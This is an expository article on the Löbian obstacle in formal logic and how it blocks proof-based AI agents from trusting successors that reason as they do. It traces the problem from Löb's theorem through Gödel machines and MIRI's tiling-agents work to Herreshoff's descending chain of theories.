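# The Löbian obstacle to self-trusting agents and the workarounds proposed for it

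## What Löb's theorem says about a theory's trust in its own proofs

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in the mathematical study of artificial agents that reason by formal proof. Such an agent acts only when it has proved that the action is safe or serves its goal. It accepts every proof it is shown, because it can check each line, yet it seems unable to accept the general statement "whatever I prove is true". This does little harm while the agent works alone, but it matters when the agent considers building a successor, either a separate machine or a modified version of itself, that will reason as it does. The agent cannot check the successor's proofs, because they do not exist yet. It knows only that the successor will act on what it proves, and it needs the general statement to conclude that the successor's actions will be safe.

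The obstacle is named after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955). Since about 2012, researchers, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, have proposed a series of workarounds. This raises the questions of whether the difficulty can be repaired without giving up too much and whether the repairs were progress. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos called a series of theories progressive if its changes add new content and some of that content is confirmed, and degenerating if the changes only accommodate difficulties.

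### Theories, proofs and the box

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of proof. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule, and a computer can check whether a list is a proof. T ⊢ φ means that the theory T proves the sentence φ.

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a theory of the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, …). Its axioms describe zero, successor ("add one"), addition and multiplication, and include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA cannot quantify over properties, so induction is a schema, an infinite family of axioms with one for each formula of the language. ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice) is a theory of sets, and is much stronger than PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes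 it as more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics. ZF is ZFC without choice.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel found a way to express statements about proofs in PA, a theory about numbers. Every formula and every list of formulas gets its own code number. The relation "x codes a proof of the formula with code y" then holds between numbers, and a formula of PA can express it because a machine can test for it. For any formula φ, "there is an x that codes a proof of φ" is therefore an arithmetical sentence, and it is true exactly when φ has a proof from the theory's axioms. Logicians abbreviate this sentence as □φ, or □_T φ where the theory needs naming. It is a sentence in T's own language, which T may prove, refute or leave undecided, whereas T ⊢ φ is a statement that a logician makes about T from outside.

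For theories such as PA the box obeys three conditions, which Löb distilled from a clumsier list in a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* label them as follows:

- **P1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- **P2.** T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **P3.** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

P1 holds for PA because a proof of φ is a finite object with a specific code n, and PA can verify by calculation that n codes a proof of φ. P2 holds because writing a proof of φ → ψ, then a proof of φ, and then ψ as the last line gives a proof of ψ. P3 is the argument for P1 carried out inside PA, and according to the notes, a full check takes about a dozen tedious pages. None of the three conditions allows an inference from □φ to φ.

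### Consistency, soundness and nonstandard numbers

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. It is sound if everything it proves is true, which for arithmetic means true of the natural numbers. Write ⊥ for some plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. The consistency of T is then a single arithmetical sentence, ¬□⊥. Soundness does not fit into one sentence, because no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth (a theorem that usually goes under Alfred Tarski's name). The nearest substitute is a family of sentences, one for each φ:

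□φ → φ

This is the soundness schema, also called a reflection principle. One theory endorses another when it proves every instance of the schema for the other theory's box. The instance for ⊥ is □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so a theory that endorsed itself would prove its own consistency.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out. If T is consistent, has axioms that a machine can recognise, and contains enough arithmetic, then T does not prove ¬□⊥. A theory can therefore be consistent without being sound. *PA is consistent* (Solovay, 2004) gives an example, which adds the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. If PA is consistent, it cannot refute the new axiom, since that would mean proving its own consistency, so the enlarged theory is consistent too. But the enlarged theory proves a falsehood, since the new axiom is false.

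Such a theory is consistent even though it asserts that a proof of ⊥ exists and nobody could ever produce one. Models of arithmetic explain why. A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms hold. The standard model of PA is the natural numbers, but there are others, and *Provability of Consistency* (2026) gives the usual construction. It adds to PA a new constant c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, and so on without end. Any finite set of these axioms holds in the natural numbers if c names a large enough number. By the compactness theorem, a set of sentences has a model whenever every finite subset has one, so the whole list has a model too. In that model, c is greater than every ordinary number. PA cannot rule out such nonstandard numbers, because all its axioms hold in the model.

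In any model of Solovay's theory, the number that "codes a proof of ⊥" is nonstandard. It satisfies the arithmetical formula for proof codes but does not decode into a finite list of lines. So □φ means only that some number satisfies the formula, and PA cannot in general show that this number is standard.

### Löb's theorem and its proof

Gödel's theorem removes one instance of the soundness schema, and one might hope to keep the rest. An agent has no use for ⊥, but it has plenty of use for "if it is provable that this action is safe, then it is safe". Löb's theorem disposes of the hope:

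If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T therefore proves an instance of the schema only where it already proves φ, and there the instance adds nothing.

The result grew out of a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had worked with a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether the theory T proves a sentence H equivalent to its own provability. Löb showed that it does. In a footnote, he credits the general theorem to the paper's referee, who was Henkin, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. T proves □H → H by construction, so by the general theorem T proves H.

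The proof needs one more tool, the diagonal lemma. For any arithmetical formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that T proves D ↔ A(the code of D). Apply this to the formula "if the sentence with code x is provable, then φ". The lemma yields a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ, or in words, "if L is provable, then φ". Now suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ. T then proves each of these lines in turn:

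1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. L → (□L → φ), which is half of line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 2 by P1.
4. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 3 by P2.
5. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 4 by P2 again.
6. □L → □□L, by P3.
7. □L → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, the supposition.
9. □L → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. L, from lines 1 and 9, since line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1.
11. □L, from line 10 by P1.
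12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

The first seven lines hold for every φ, true or false, without any assumption. T always proves that if L is provable, then φ is provable. Only line 8 goes from "φ is provable" to φ, and if T can make that step for a given φ, the rest of the argument proves φ.

Löb closed the paper with a version in ordinary language. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A". Suppose B is true. Then its condition holds, so A is true. This shows that if B is true, A is true, which is what B states. So B is true, and therefore A is true, whatever A is. The lecture notes use the same reasoning to prove that Santa Claus exists. The paradox arises in ordinary language because everyone accepts the step from "A is true" to A. Theories of arithmetic, with "provable" in place of "true", avoid it because they do not in general prove that if A is provable, then A.

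Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is ⊥. If T proved its own consistency, ¬□⊥, it would also prove □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it would prove ⊥. A consistent T therefore does not prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem can also be derived from Gödel's. Suppose T ⊢ □φ → φ. Then T + ¬φ proves ¬□φ, that is, that T does not prove φ. It also proves that if T does not prove φ, adding ¬φ to T creates no contradiction. So T + ¬φ proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

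The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes a small modal logic called GL, whose characteristic axiom is Löb's theorem expressed with the box: □(□φ → φ) → □φ. In 1976 Solovay proved that GL yields every principle that can be stated with the box and the ordinary connectives and whose instances PA always proves. No undiscovered principle of this kind could therefore give PA part of what the schema would have given, so a repair has to change the theory, the box, or what the agent demands of its successor.

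Redefining the box helps only a little. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser proposed to count φ as provable only if some proof of φ exists and no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code. In a consistent theory this definition picks out exactly the usual theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory can prove its own consistency when Rosser's box expresses it. But this gives no real assurance, because the sentence proved means only that any proof of ⊥ comes after some proof of ¬⊥, which can also be true of an inconsistent theory. T also still cannot prove the full soundness schema. Let D be a sentence equivalent to ¬□D. The schema would give □D → D, so □D would imply its own denial, and T would prove ¬□D. Then T would prove D, and by P1 also □D, a contradiction. This argument uses only P1, which Rosser's box satisfies whenever the theory is consistent.

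The box can also stand for belief or knowledge, as in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024). Löb's theorem then applies to an agent whose beliefs obey the counterparts of P1, P2 and P3, and who can entertain sentences like L.

### What a theory can still do with proofs

Löb's theorem still allows a theory T to use a specific proof. For each particular number n, T proves the sentence "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". If n does code a proof of φ, T proves φ by following that proof. If it does not, T can verify this by calculation, and the conditional holds trivially. But unless T already proves φ, it cannot prove the single sentence that covers all n at once, because that sentence must also hold for nonstandard n. An agent that reasons in T can therefore rely on any proof it reads, but not on being told only that a proof exists.

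The parent agent needs the soundness schema to infer φ from "my successor has proved φ". It already relies on T when it acts, so it isn't seeking reassurance about T. Chow (2018) argues in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, and it seems right, that a theory's proof of its own consistency would hardly reassure anyone who doubted the theory, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

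A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is sound. ZF proves that PA is sound by the argument most mathematicians would give. It first proves that the set N of natural numbers exists, along with addition and multiplication on it. Because N is a set, ZF can define what it means for an arithmetical formula to hold in N, working up from simple formulas to complex ones. By Tarski's theorem, PA has no such definition for its own language. ZF then proves that each axiom of PA holds in N. For the induction axioms, it uses the fact that the numbers satisfying a given formula form a set. If this set contains 0, and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, then it is all of N, since N is by definition the smallest such set. The rules of proof preserve truth in N, so by induction on the length of proofs, every theorem of PA holds in N.

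φ is in the language of arithmetic and ZF is in the language of set theory, so φ must be translated. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) gives the standard translation, which replaces "for all x" with "for all x in N" throughout. Under that translation, ZF proves □_PA φ → φ for every arithmetical φ.

This endorsement is only as reliable as the theory used to prove it. Chow notes that the argument needs much less than all of ZFC, but more than the idea of an unending sequence of numbers. It assumes that formulas with any number of alternating quantifiers ("for every x there is a y such that for every z…") express definite properties of N. In a 2010 lecture, the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky declined to accept this assumption and took seriously the possibility that PA is inconsistent. Chow replies that every consistency proof assumes something, and that one eventually has to take some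 starting point as given.

Suppose a reliable machine reports that it found a proof in PA that a certain program never halts, and that it has since erased the proof. Someone who accepts ZF and reasons in it can conclude that the program never halts. Someone who reasons in PA can conclude only that a proof exists, and has to find one again before concluding that the program never halts. If the erased proof was in ZF, the ZF reasoner also has to find a proof again.

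## 2003 to 2013: how the obstacle appeared in models of self-modifying agents

### The Gödel machine

The obstacle first appeared in artificial intelligence with the Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) presented it as a general problem solver that could improve itself without human help.

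The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, whatever is known about the environment, the machine's own initial code, and a utility function, typically the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher produces pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite and a proof, until some proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

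u(switch to the rewrite at time t) > u(keep the present code at time t)

Here u is the utility. The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

This criterion is demanding because keeping the present code means continuing to search, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite that the searcher would find later. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it now is better than waiting for an alternative.

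The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which seems too weak. A machine with consistent but unsound axioms, like those in Solovay's example, might prove a false target theorem and make itself worse. The conclusion requires axioms that are sound, at least about utility. Someone studying the machine from outside can assume this soundness, but the machine cannot prove it from its own axioms.

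Schmidhuber does discuss Gödel's limits. The machine has to ignore any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove, but he thinks this should not worry anyone, since without a proof "humans cannot do much either". On this view, incompleteness makes the machine miss an occasional improvement. In October 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute (renamed MIRI in 2013), suggested in the mailing-list thread *A difficulty with AI reflectivity* that the loss might be much larger. Yudkowsky (2004) argued that to install a new proof checker, the machine must prove the soundness schema (if the checker accepts P, then P).

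Two readers thought this requirement was too strong. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, suggested proving only that whatever the new checker accepts is either true or something the old checker would have accepted. Wei Dai pointed out that the purpose of a new prover is speed, so the machine only needs to prove that the new prover and the old one prove the same theorems. Löb's theorem does not block such a proof.

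Yudkowsky replied that equivalence does not yield a target theorem. If the machine's first program repeatedly presses a button that gives it the equivalent of an electric shock, a rewrite that does the same thing twice as fast delivers twice as many shocks, and utility falls. To prove that a faster version is better, the machine also needs the premise that the old system works well. Schmidhuber gives a contrary example, in which it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a proof-search subroutine repays the time spent on the change, but that proof needs some reason to expect good results from further searching. If those results are to come from later rewrites, the proof needs the premise that rewrites the machine proves useful will be useful.

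Yudkowsky also sketched a patch. A new proof checker would pass if it accepted only what the old one would accept, and any other rewrite would pass if it raised expected utility on the assumption that the checker is right. He was dissatisfied with this because some parts of the machine, such as the interface between the checker and everything else, would have to stay fixed, so the machine could no longer rewrite all of itself by a single standard. He also had not formalised the idea, and he warned that it might contain a serious flaw.

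Michael Roy Ames (2004), in the same thread, doubted that there was a problem. He argued that people act with a reasonable level of doubt and move on to the next question, whereas the Gödel machine requires complete proof. Later attempts to replace proof with probability start from a similar idea.

### Weaver's rational actor and the 2011 talk

The mathematician Nik Weaver reached a closely related puzzle in *Predicativity beyond Γ_0*, a 2005 paper about the foundations of mathematics rather than machines. Predicativists accept only sets that can be built from things already given, and Weaver asks how far they can count through the infinite ordinals.

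Ordinals continue the counting numbers past the finite. After 0, 1, 2, … comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The ordinals are well-ordered, which means every non-empty collection of them has a least member. On the standard view, a predicativist can establish every ordinal below the one called Γ_0, but not Γ_0 itself.

Weaver's objection applies to any claim of this form. Suppose outsiders can show that a rational actor A would accept every statement in some set S. Then A should be able to see this too and go beyond S, for instance by asserting that S is consistent. So S was not the full set of statements that A would accept. In the case of Γ_0, which is the limit of a sequence of ordinals γ_0, γ_1, γ_2, …, essentially the same argument can be used to get from each one to the next. Someone who understands that argument and accepts induction should conclude that every γ_n is an ordinal, which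 is enough to reach Γ_0.

Weaver considers several ways out. The actor might be unable to recognise S as a legitimate set, might lack the language to express S's consistency, or might see that each statement in S has an acceptable proof and still be unable to accept them all. Weaver finds it hard to imagine a plausible set of beliefs that would cause this last failure, but by Löb's theorem PA is in this position. It can prove that it has a proof of φ(n) for every n without being able to prove that φ(n) holds for every n.

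The missing step is a form of the soundness schema, which Weaver calls the formalised ω-rule:

for every n, if φ(n) is provable, then φ(n)

Each formula φ with a number variable has one such axiom. This form is stronger than the schema for single sentences because each axiom covers infinitely many sentences. An agent needs this form to reason about all the actions open to its successor.

Yudkowsky brought the problem to a wider audience in a talk at the 2011 Singularity Summit. A forum post, *AI reflection problem*, summarises it and considers the obvious remedy of adding □P → P to the AI's axioms for every P. If □ means provability in the enlarged theory, that theory is inconsistent by Löb's theorem. If □ means provability in the old theory, the enlarged theory is stronger and implies that whatever the old one proves is true, but it still doesn't imply this about its own proofs.

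One commenter on the post asked whether the Gödel machine would make even a single rewrite. In a simple world it might. If pressing a lever gives the maximum reward, the machine can prove that it should turn itself into a lever-presser without reasoning about its proof checker. In harder cases the best strategy may not be computable, or the axioms may be too weak to prove that it is best, and then the search might never end, with or without Löb's theorem. Another commenter noted that the machine avoids some of the difficulty because the target theorem compares the new design with the old one. But this leaves a strange asymmetry between the agents the machine would turn itself into through its rewriting module and the agents it would let replace it in any other way.

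### A parent, a successor and a goal

In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff released a draft called *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, which replaced the Gödel machine with a much simpler model. They treat self-modification as a special case of building another agent, in which the successor runs on the same hardware and takes the original agent's place. They had refined the work at two MIRI workshops, one in November 2012 with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano and one in April 2013.

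The draft contains technical ways round the obstacle, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not argue that the obstacle makes self-modifying AI impossible. Nor did they propose that anyone build an AI that acts only on proofs. First-order logic, in which PA and ZFC are written, fits most real environments badly. The post that announced an early version of the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, gives a practical reason for using it: logicians have already worked out the machinery by which first-order theories describe their own proofs.

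Interest in proof came from a worry that errors would accumulate. If each self-modification had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the agent's goal, a thousand modifications would corrupt it with a probability of about 63 per cent. Proofs from true axioms carry no such risk, however many the agent relies on. This partly answers Ames, since a level of doubt that is reasonable for one decision may be too high for a long series.

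The parent in the model is A1, and the successor it may build is A0. Both have the goal G, a condition that an outcome either meets or fails to meet, and both reason in a theory T. Write do(b) for "A0 performs the action b". A0 follows one rule:

A0 performs b only if it has found a proof in T of do(b) → G.

A1 does not know which actions A0 will choose, since A0 may be faster or cleverer. It can inspect A0's design, however, and confirm, say, that the motors move only after the proof checker has accepted a proof. It can therefore prove:

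1. For every b, do(b) → □(do(b) → G).

What A1 needs before it builds A0 is a statement without the box:

2. For every b, do(b) → G.

The gap between them is this:

3. For every b, □(do(b) → G) → (do(b) → G).

Line 3 is the formalised ω-rule for the formula do(b) → G. Suppose T proves it. T can also prove that if line 2 has a proof, then do(b) → G has a proof for each separate b, and line 2 then follows by line 3. So T proves that if line 2 is provable, then line 2 holds. By Löb's theorem, T then proves line 2. A1 can therefore prove line 3 only if it can already prove that every action A0 might take would achieve the goal, and in that case A0's rule about proofs adds nothing.

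Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate the situation with two registers that should end up holding numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. A correct pair earns $20, a wrong pair costs $1,000, and doing nothing earns $0. Suppose A1 has not worked out the answer and can build A0 to look for it. A0 will write a pair only after proving it correct. A0 might find 2 and 6, or it might find nothing, and A1 cannot predict which.

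Because A0 may find nothing, A1 cannot expect to prove that building it achieves G. The draft therefore adds a null outcome, written ∅, in which nothing important changes. A0 now acts only on a proof of do(b) → (∅ ∨ G), where ∨ means "or", and A1 must also prove that if A0 takes no action, the outcome is ∅. In the example, it would be enough for A1 to know that A0 will bring in either $0 or $20, since building A0 would then risk nothing.

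A1 can prove that A0 will write only pairs that T proves correct, but it cannot conclude that those pairs are correct, so it cannot rule out losing $1,000. For example, the pair 3 and 5 has the right sum, but its product is 15 instead of 12. T can prove that 15 is not 12, so if T also proved the pair correct, T would be inconsistent. To rule out such a pair, A1 lacks only a proof that its own theory, T, is consistent, even though it relies on that consistency in every other decision. For goals that involve more than a simple calculation, proving consistency would not be enough, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements about them.

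Nor can A1 wait and check A0's proof, because in this model A0 acts without asking again.

### Chains of weaker theories

The difficulty disappears if A0 reasons in a weaker theory than A1. Let T+1 be T together with the formalised ω-rule for proofs in T. A parent that reasons in T+1 can derive line 3 for any successor that reasons in T, and so can approve it. Let T+2 be T+1 together with the same rule for proofs in T+1, and so on. An agent that reasons in T+100 can approve a successor that reasons in T+99. If each generation moves down one step, the hundredth successor reasons in plain T and can approve only agents with still weaker theories.

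Letting an agent take its own consistency as an extra assumption does not help. A commenter on the 2011 post had already noticed that such an agent could copy its theorem prover but not the decision rule that allowed the copying, because it has no proof that actions that are good on the assumption of consistency are good without it. The extra assumption gives the agent a stronger system, but its successor still has to use a weaker one.

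An agent can also start with the stronger theory T+ω, which contains the axioms of every T+n with n finite. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so every proof in T+ω is already a proof in some T+n. T+ω therefore endorses each T+n, but not itself. A parent in T+ω can give its successor T+n for any finite n, but n then decreases with each generation. Starting above T+ω only postpones this. A parent in T+(ω + ω) can give its successor T+(ω + n), but n again decreases until an agent reaches T+ω and has to pick a finite number.

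The chain is finite, however large the first agent's ordinal is. Each agent has a smaller ordinal than its parent, and ordinals are well-ordered, so an infinite chain would contain an agent with the least ordinal. But that agent's successor would have a smaller one, which is a contradiction. Agents that build successors have to move down the same hierarchy that predicativists climb in Weaver's paper to reach stronger theories.

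The mathematical strength lost on the way is real, as Goodstein sequences show. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in powers of 2, with the exponents also in powers of 2. The next term comes from replacing every 2 with 3 and subtracting 1. The term after that comes from writing the result in powers of 3 in the same way, replacing every 3 with 4, and subtracting 1 again, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for so long that the number of steps before it reaches 0 has more than 121 million digits.

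Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. His proof replaces the base at each stage with ω, which turns the sequence from 4 into a list of ordinals starting at ω^ω. Subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller at every step, and a decreasing list of ordinals must end, which is also why every chain of successors ends.

In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, which states that every Goodstein sequence ends. PA can prove this for each particular starting number, and because those proofs follow one recipe, it can also prove that such a proof exists for every starting number. PA cannot infer from this that all the sequences end, but PA+1 can, because the formalised ω-rule allows exactly that inference. Suppose a parent that reasons in PA+1 relies on some procedure because it can prove that the procedure always finishes, and that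 the proof depends on Goodstein's theorem. Its successor, reasoning in PA, would have to give the procedure up, even though the parent built the successor as an improvement.

### Three principles that conflict, and what a solution should do

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff trace the obstacle to three principles, each of which seems reasonable for a self-improving agent. The Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is that a parent should not need to predict its successor's particular actions. If it could predict them, the successor would hardly be cleverer than the parent. In the model, the parent A1 therefore reasons only about "every b". A parent that gave up this principle could work out which pair its successor A0 will write and check that pair itself, without relying on the soundness of T, but then it would not need A0.

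The tiling principle is that an agent should be able to approve successors with much the same design as its own, as identical tiles cover a floor. Giving this up leads to the shrinking chains, in which each successor loses a level of its theory. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) say the principle matters because they expect an advanced AI to modify itself regularly while leaving most of its architecture alone most of the time. An agent that lost a level with every small repair would soon run out. The paper's own agents, which closely resemble Gödel machines and approve only modifications they can prove safe, also face the Löbian obstacle.

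According to the naturalistic principle, agents are part of the world, and an agent should judge building another agent by its consequences, as it would any other action. An agent that drops this principle can use a split criterion. It performs an ordinary action only if it proves in T that the action achieves G, and it builds an agent only if it proves that the new agent follows the same split criterion, also using T. A1 can then approve A0 by inspecting its design. It doesn't need line 3, because it no longer has to prove that A0's actions will achieve G. A0 can approve a successor in the same way, so the sequence of agents can continue indefinitely without moving to weaker theories.

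This is close to the patch that Yudkowsky sketched for the Gödel machine in 2004, and it has a similar defect. The agent approves a copy of its own rule without having concluded that a copy would serve the goal. The agent also has to distinguish building an agent from doing anything else. Consider a device that finds proofs in T and opens a valve when it finds the right one. It is unclear whether the agent should treat the device as a successor and compare rules, or treat it as plumbing and ask what will happen to the water. If it treats the device as plumbing, it is back at line 3. The asymmetry that the commenter found in the Gödel machine in 2011 has the same cause.

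The draft then lists four things a satisfactory agent should be able to do. The first is indefinite tiling, which means starting an endless line of successors whose strength never falls below some fixed level. The split criterion achieves this, which is one reason to require more than tiling.

The answer to Weaver's puzzle is coherent quantified belief, the principle that an agent should accept that φ(n) holds for every n if it knows it would accept φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. Peano arithmetic (PA) doesn't satisfy this principle, because it proves that each instance of Goodstein's theorem is provable in PA but doesn't prove the theorem itself.

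Reflective trust is an agent's trust in its own future reasoning. If the agent learns that it will come to believe φ by the methods it now uses, it should treat this as equivalent to already believing φ. Naturalistic trust extends the same confidence to other reasoners in the environment. If an agent finds a machine that reasons soundly by the agent's own standards, the agent should be able to use the machine's conclusions, even if it didn't build the machine and the machine doesn't count as a successor.

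An agent could meet some of these requirements and miss others. For example, it could approve an endless sequence of successors and still be unable to generalise as Weaver's actor should. This matters for the two constructions in the draft that get round the obstacle.

### Two repairs that fail

The draft also describes attempts that do not work, and these are useful because each looks sound until one applies Löb's theorem to it.

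One attempt gives the agent a more generous standard for action. Write Safe(b) for the statement that b leads to ∅ or G. Requiring a proof of Safe(b) leads to line 3, so the agent uses a weaker condition ψ(b), which the diagonal lemma allows it to define in terms of itself:

ψ(b) ↔ Safe(b) ∨ □ψ(b)

In words, b is acceptable if it is safe or if there is a proof that it is acceptable. A parent can trust a successor that uses this standard, because the successor acts only when it has proved ψ(b). The parent therefore knows □ψ(b), and ψ(b) follows from the definition. One would expect the nested proofs to end in a proof of safety.

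By the definition of ψ, T proves □ψ(b) → ψ(b) for every b, so by Löb's theorem it also proves ψ(b) for every b. The agent can therefore approve any action, including writing 3 and 5 in the registers. Apart from the clause about safety, which this proof doesn't use, ψ(b) is Henkin's sentence, which Löb showed to be a theorem.

Another attempt keeps the ordinary standard of safety and uses an infinite sequence of theories T_0, T_1, T_2, …, where each T_n consists of T and the soundness schema for T_{n+1}. A parent in T_0 can then approve a successor in T_1, which can approve one in T_2, and so on. No theory in the sequence explicitly asserts its own soundness, and because the indices increase, the agents never run out of theories to pass on. Each theory's axioms refer to the next theory, but the definition is not circular, since a single program can list the axioms of T_n for any given n.

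T_0 is inconsistent because the theories are too similar. Raising every index in a T_0 proof by one gives a T_1 proof, since axioms about T_1 become axioms about T_2 and the rules of proof still apply. T_0 can prove that this always works. So for any φ that mentions no index, T_0 proves □_0 φ → □_1 φ, where the subscripts show which theory the box refers to. Its axioms include □_1 φ → φ. Together these give □_0 φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem T_0 proves φ. Since φ could be ⊥, T_0 proves a contradiction.

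This attempt can be repaired, unlike the standard ψ. T_0 fails because it can prove that raising the indices is always safe, and the descending chain of theories in the 2013 draft blocks that proof.

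## 2012 and 2013: descending chains of theories and parametric polymorphism

### A condition on every endorsement

Marcello Herreshoff's repair keeps the infinite sequence of theories but attaches a condition to every endorsement. The theories are T−0, T−1, T−2 and so on, where T is PA. The axioms of T−n are those of T and, for each formula φ, the axiom

ψ(n) → (for every x, if T−(n+1) proves φ(x), then φ(x))

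The condition ψ(n) is the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF". For any particular n, T can check this by decoding n. If ZF is consistent, every check confirms ψ(n), so T proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, one at a time. T−0 then derives the formalised ω-rule for proofs in T−1 from ψ(0) and its own axioms, and T−1 derives it for proofs in T−2. A parent that reasons in T−0 can therefore approve a successor that reasons in T−1, which can approve one in T−2, and this can continue indefinitely because the indices increase.

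MIRI's researchers nicknamed this kind of chain the waterfall. Its definition looks circular, since the axioms of each theory mention the next one and there is no last theory to start from. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition. Will Sawin found the proof at a MIRI workshop in December 2013, with contributions from Benja Fallenstein.

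### How the condition blocks the collapse

Without the condition, T could prove that raising every index in a proof is always safe, and by Löb's theorem the chain would collapse. With the condition, T−n relies on ψ(n) to endorse T−(n+1), so a proof with every index raised by one relies on ψ(n+1) instead. The theory can verify this new condition for any particular n. To prove that the step is always safe, however, T would need to prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, which means proving that ZF is consistent. PA cannot prove this, because ZF proves everything that PA proves and would then prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem therefore does not apply.

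### The first bad line

Blocking one route to a contradiction does not rule out others, so Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also prove in their draft that the chain is consistent. The proof uses a theory U, which adds to T a predicate "true" for sentences of arithmetic and axioms for that predicate. U proves that the axioms of T are true and that the rules of proof preserve truth.

Suppose T−0 proves a contradiction. The last line of the proof is false, so there is a first false line. This line is not an axiom of T, and the rules cannot have produced it, because every earlier line is true. It must be one of the new axioms, which are conditionals that begin with ψ(0). A conditional is false only if its condition is true and its conclusion is false, so ψ(0) is true and T−1 proves some false sentence. The proof of that sentence also has a first false line, so ψ(1) is true and T−2 proves a false sentence.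 By induction, ψ(n) is true for every n.

U therefore proves that if T−0 is inconsistent, ZF is consistent. If T−0 were inconsistent, U would prove that it is, and so would prove that ZF is consistent. But every proof in U can be carried out in ZF, because ZF can define truth in the set of natural numbers. ZF would then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T−0 is too.

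The later theories are consistent for a simpler reason. If T−1 proved a contradiction, T−0 could verify that proof. But T−0 also proves that T−1 is consistent, so T−0 would be inconsistent. By the same argument, T−2 is consistent if T−1 is, and so on down the chain.

### What the agents come to believe

The drawback of this repair is that every theory in the chain proves that ZF is inconsistent. Let C be the statement that ZF is consistent, and let J be the sentence "for every n, T−n proves ¬C". The following argument can be carried out in T. Suppose that T proves J. Then each T−n proves that T−(n+1) proves ¬C. Now add C to the axioms of T−n. Since C implies ψ(n), the enlarged theory proves that if T−(n+1) proves ¬C, then ¬C holds. It therefore proves ¬C. This means that T−n alone proves that C implies ¬C, and hence proves ¬C. The same reasoning applies to every n, so J holds. T therefore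 proves □J → J, and Löb's theorem gives J.

An agent that reasons in T−0 therefore believes that some number codes a contradiction in ZF, although it can verify that any particular number it checks does not. It also believes that its line of successors will reach a generation n at which ψ(n) fails and the axioms of T−n no longer endorse anything. If ZF is consistent, no such generation exists. Like Solovay's example of a consistent theory with a false axiom, T−0 has only nonstandard models, in which the number coding the contradiction is larger than every ordinary number.

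The false belief could do damage outside mathematics. Suppose the agent wants a lamp to be lit at some time, and it can connect the lamp to a program that searches for contradictions in ZF and switches the lamp on when it finds one. T−0 proves that the lamp will be lit, but if ZF is consistent, the lamp will never turn on.

T−0 also does worse than PA on Weaver's puzzle. PA merely fails to generalise, whereas T−0 proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, but also proves that ψ(n) fails for some n.

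It would be better if the agent doubted something less important than ZF, but the condition has to concern a theory whose consistency the chain cannot prove. PA, for example, would not work. If ψ(n) meant "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA", T−0 would prove that PA is inconsistent, by the argument just given. T−0 would also prove that PA is consistent, because it endorses T−1, which contains PA. T−0 would therefore be inconsistent.

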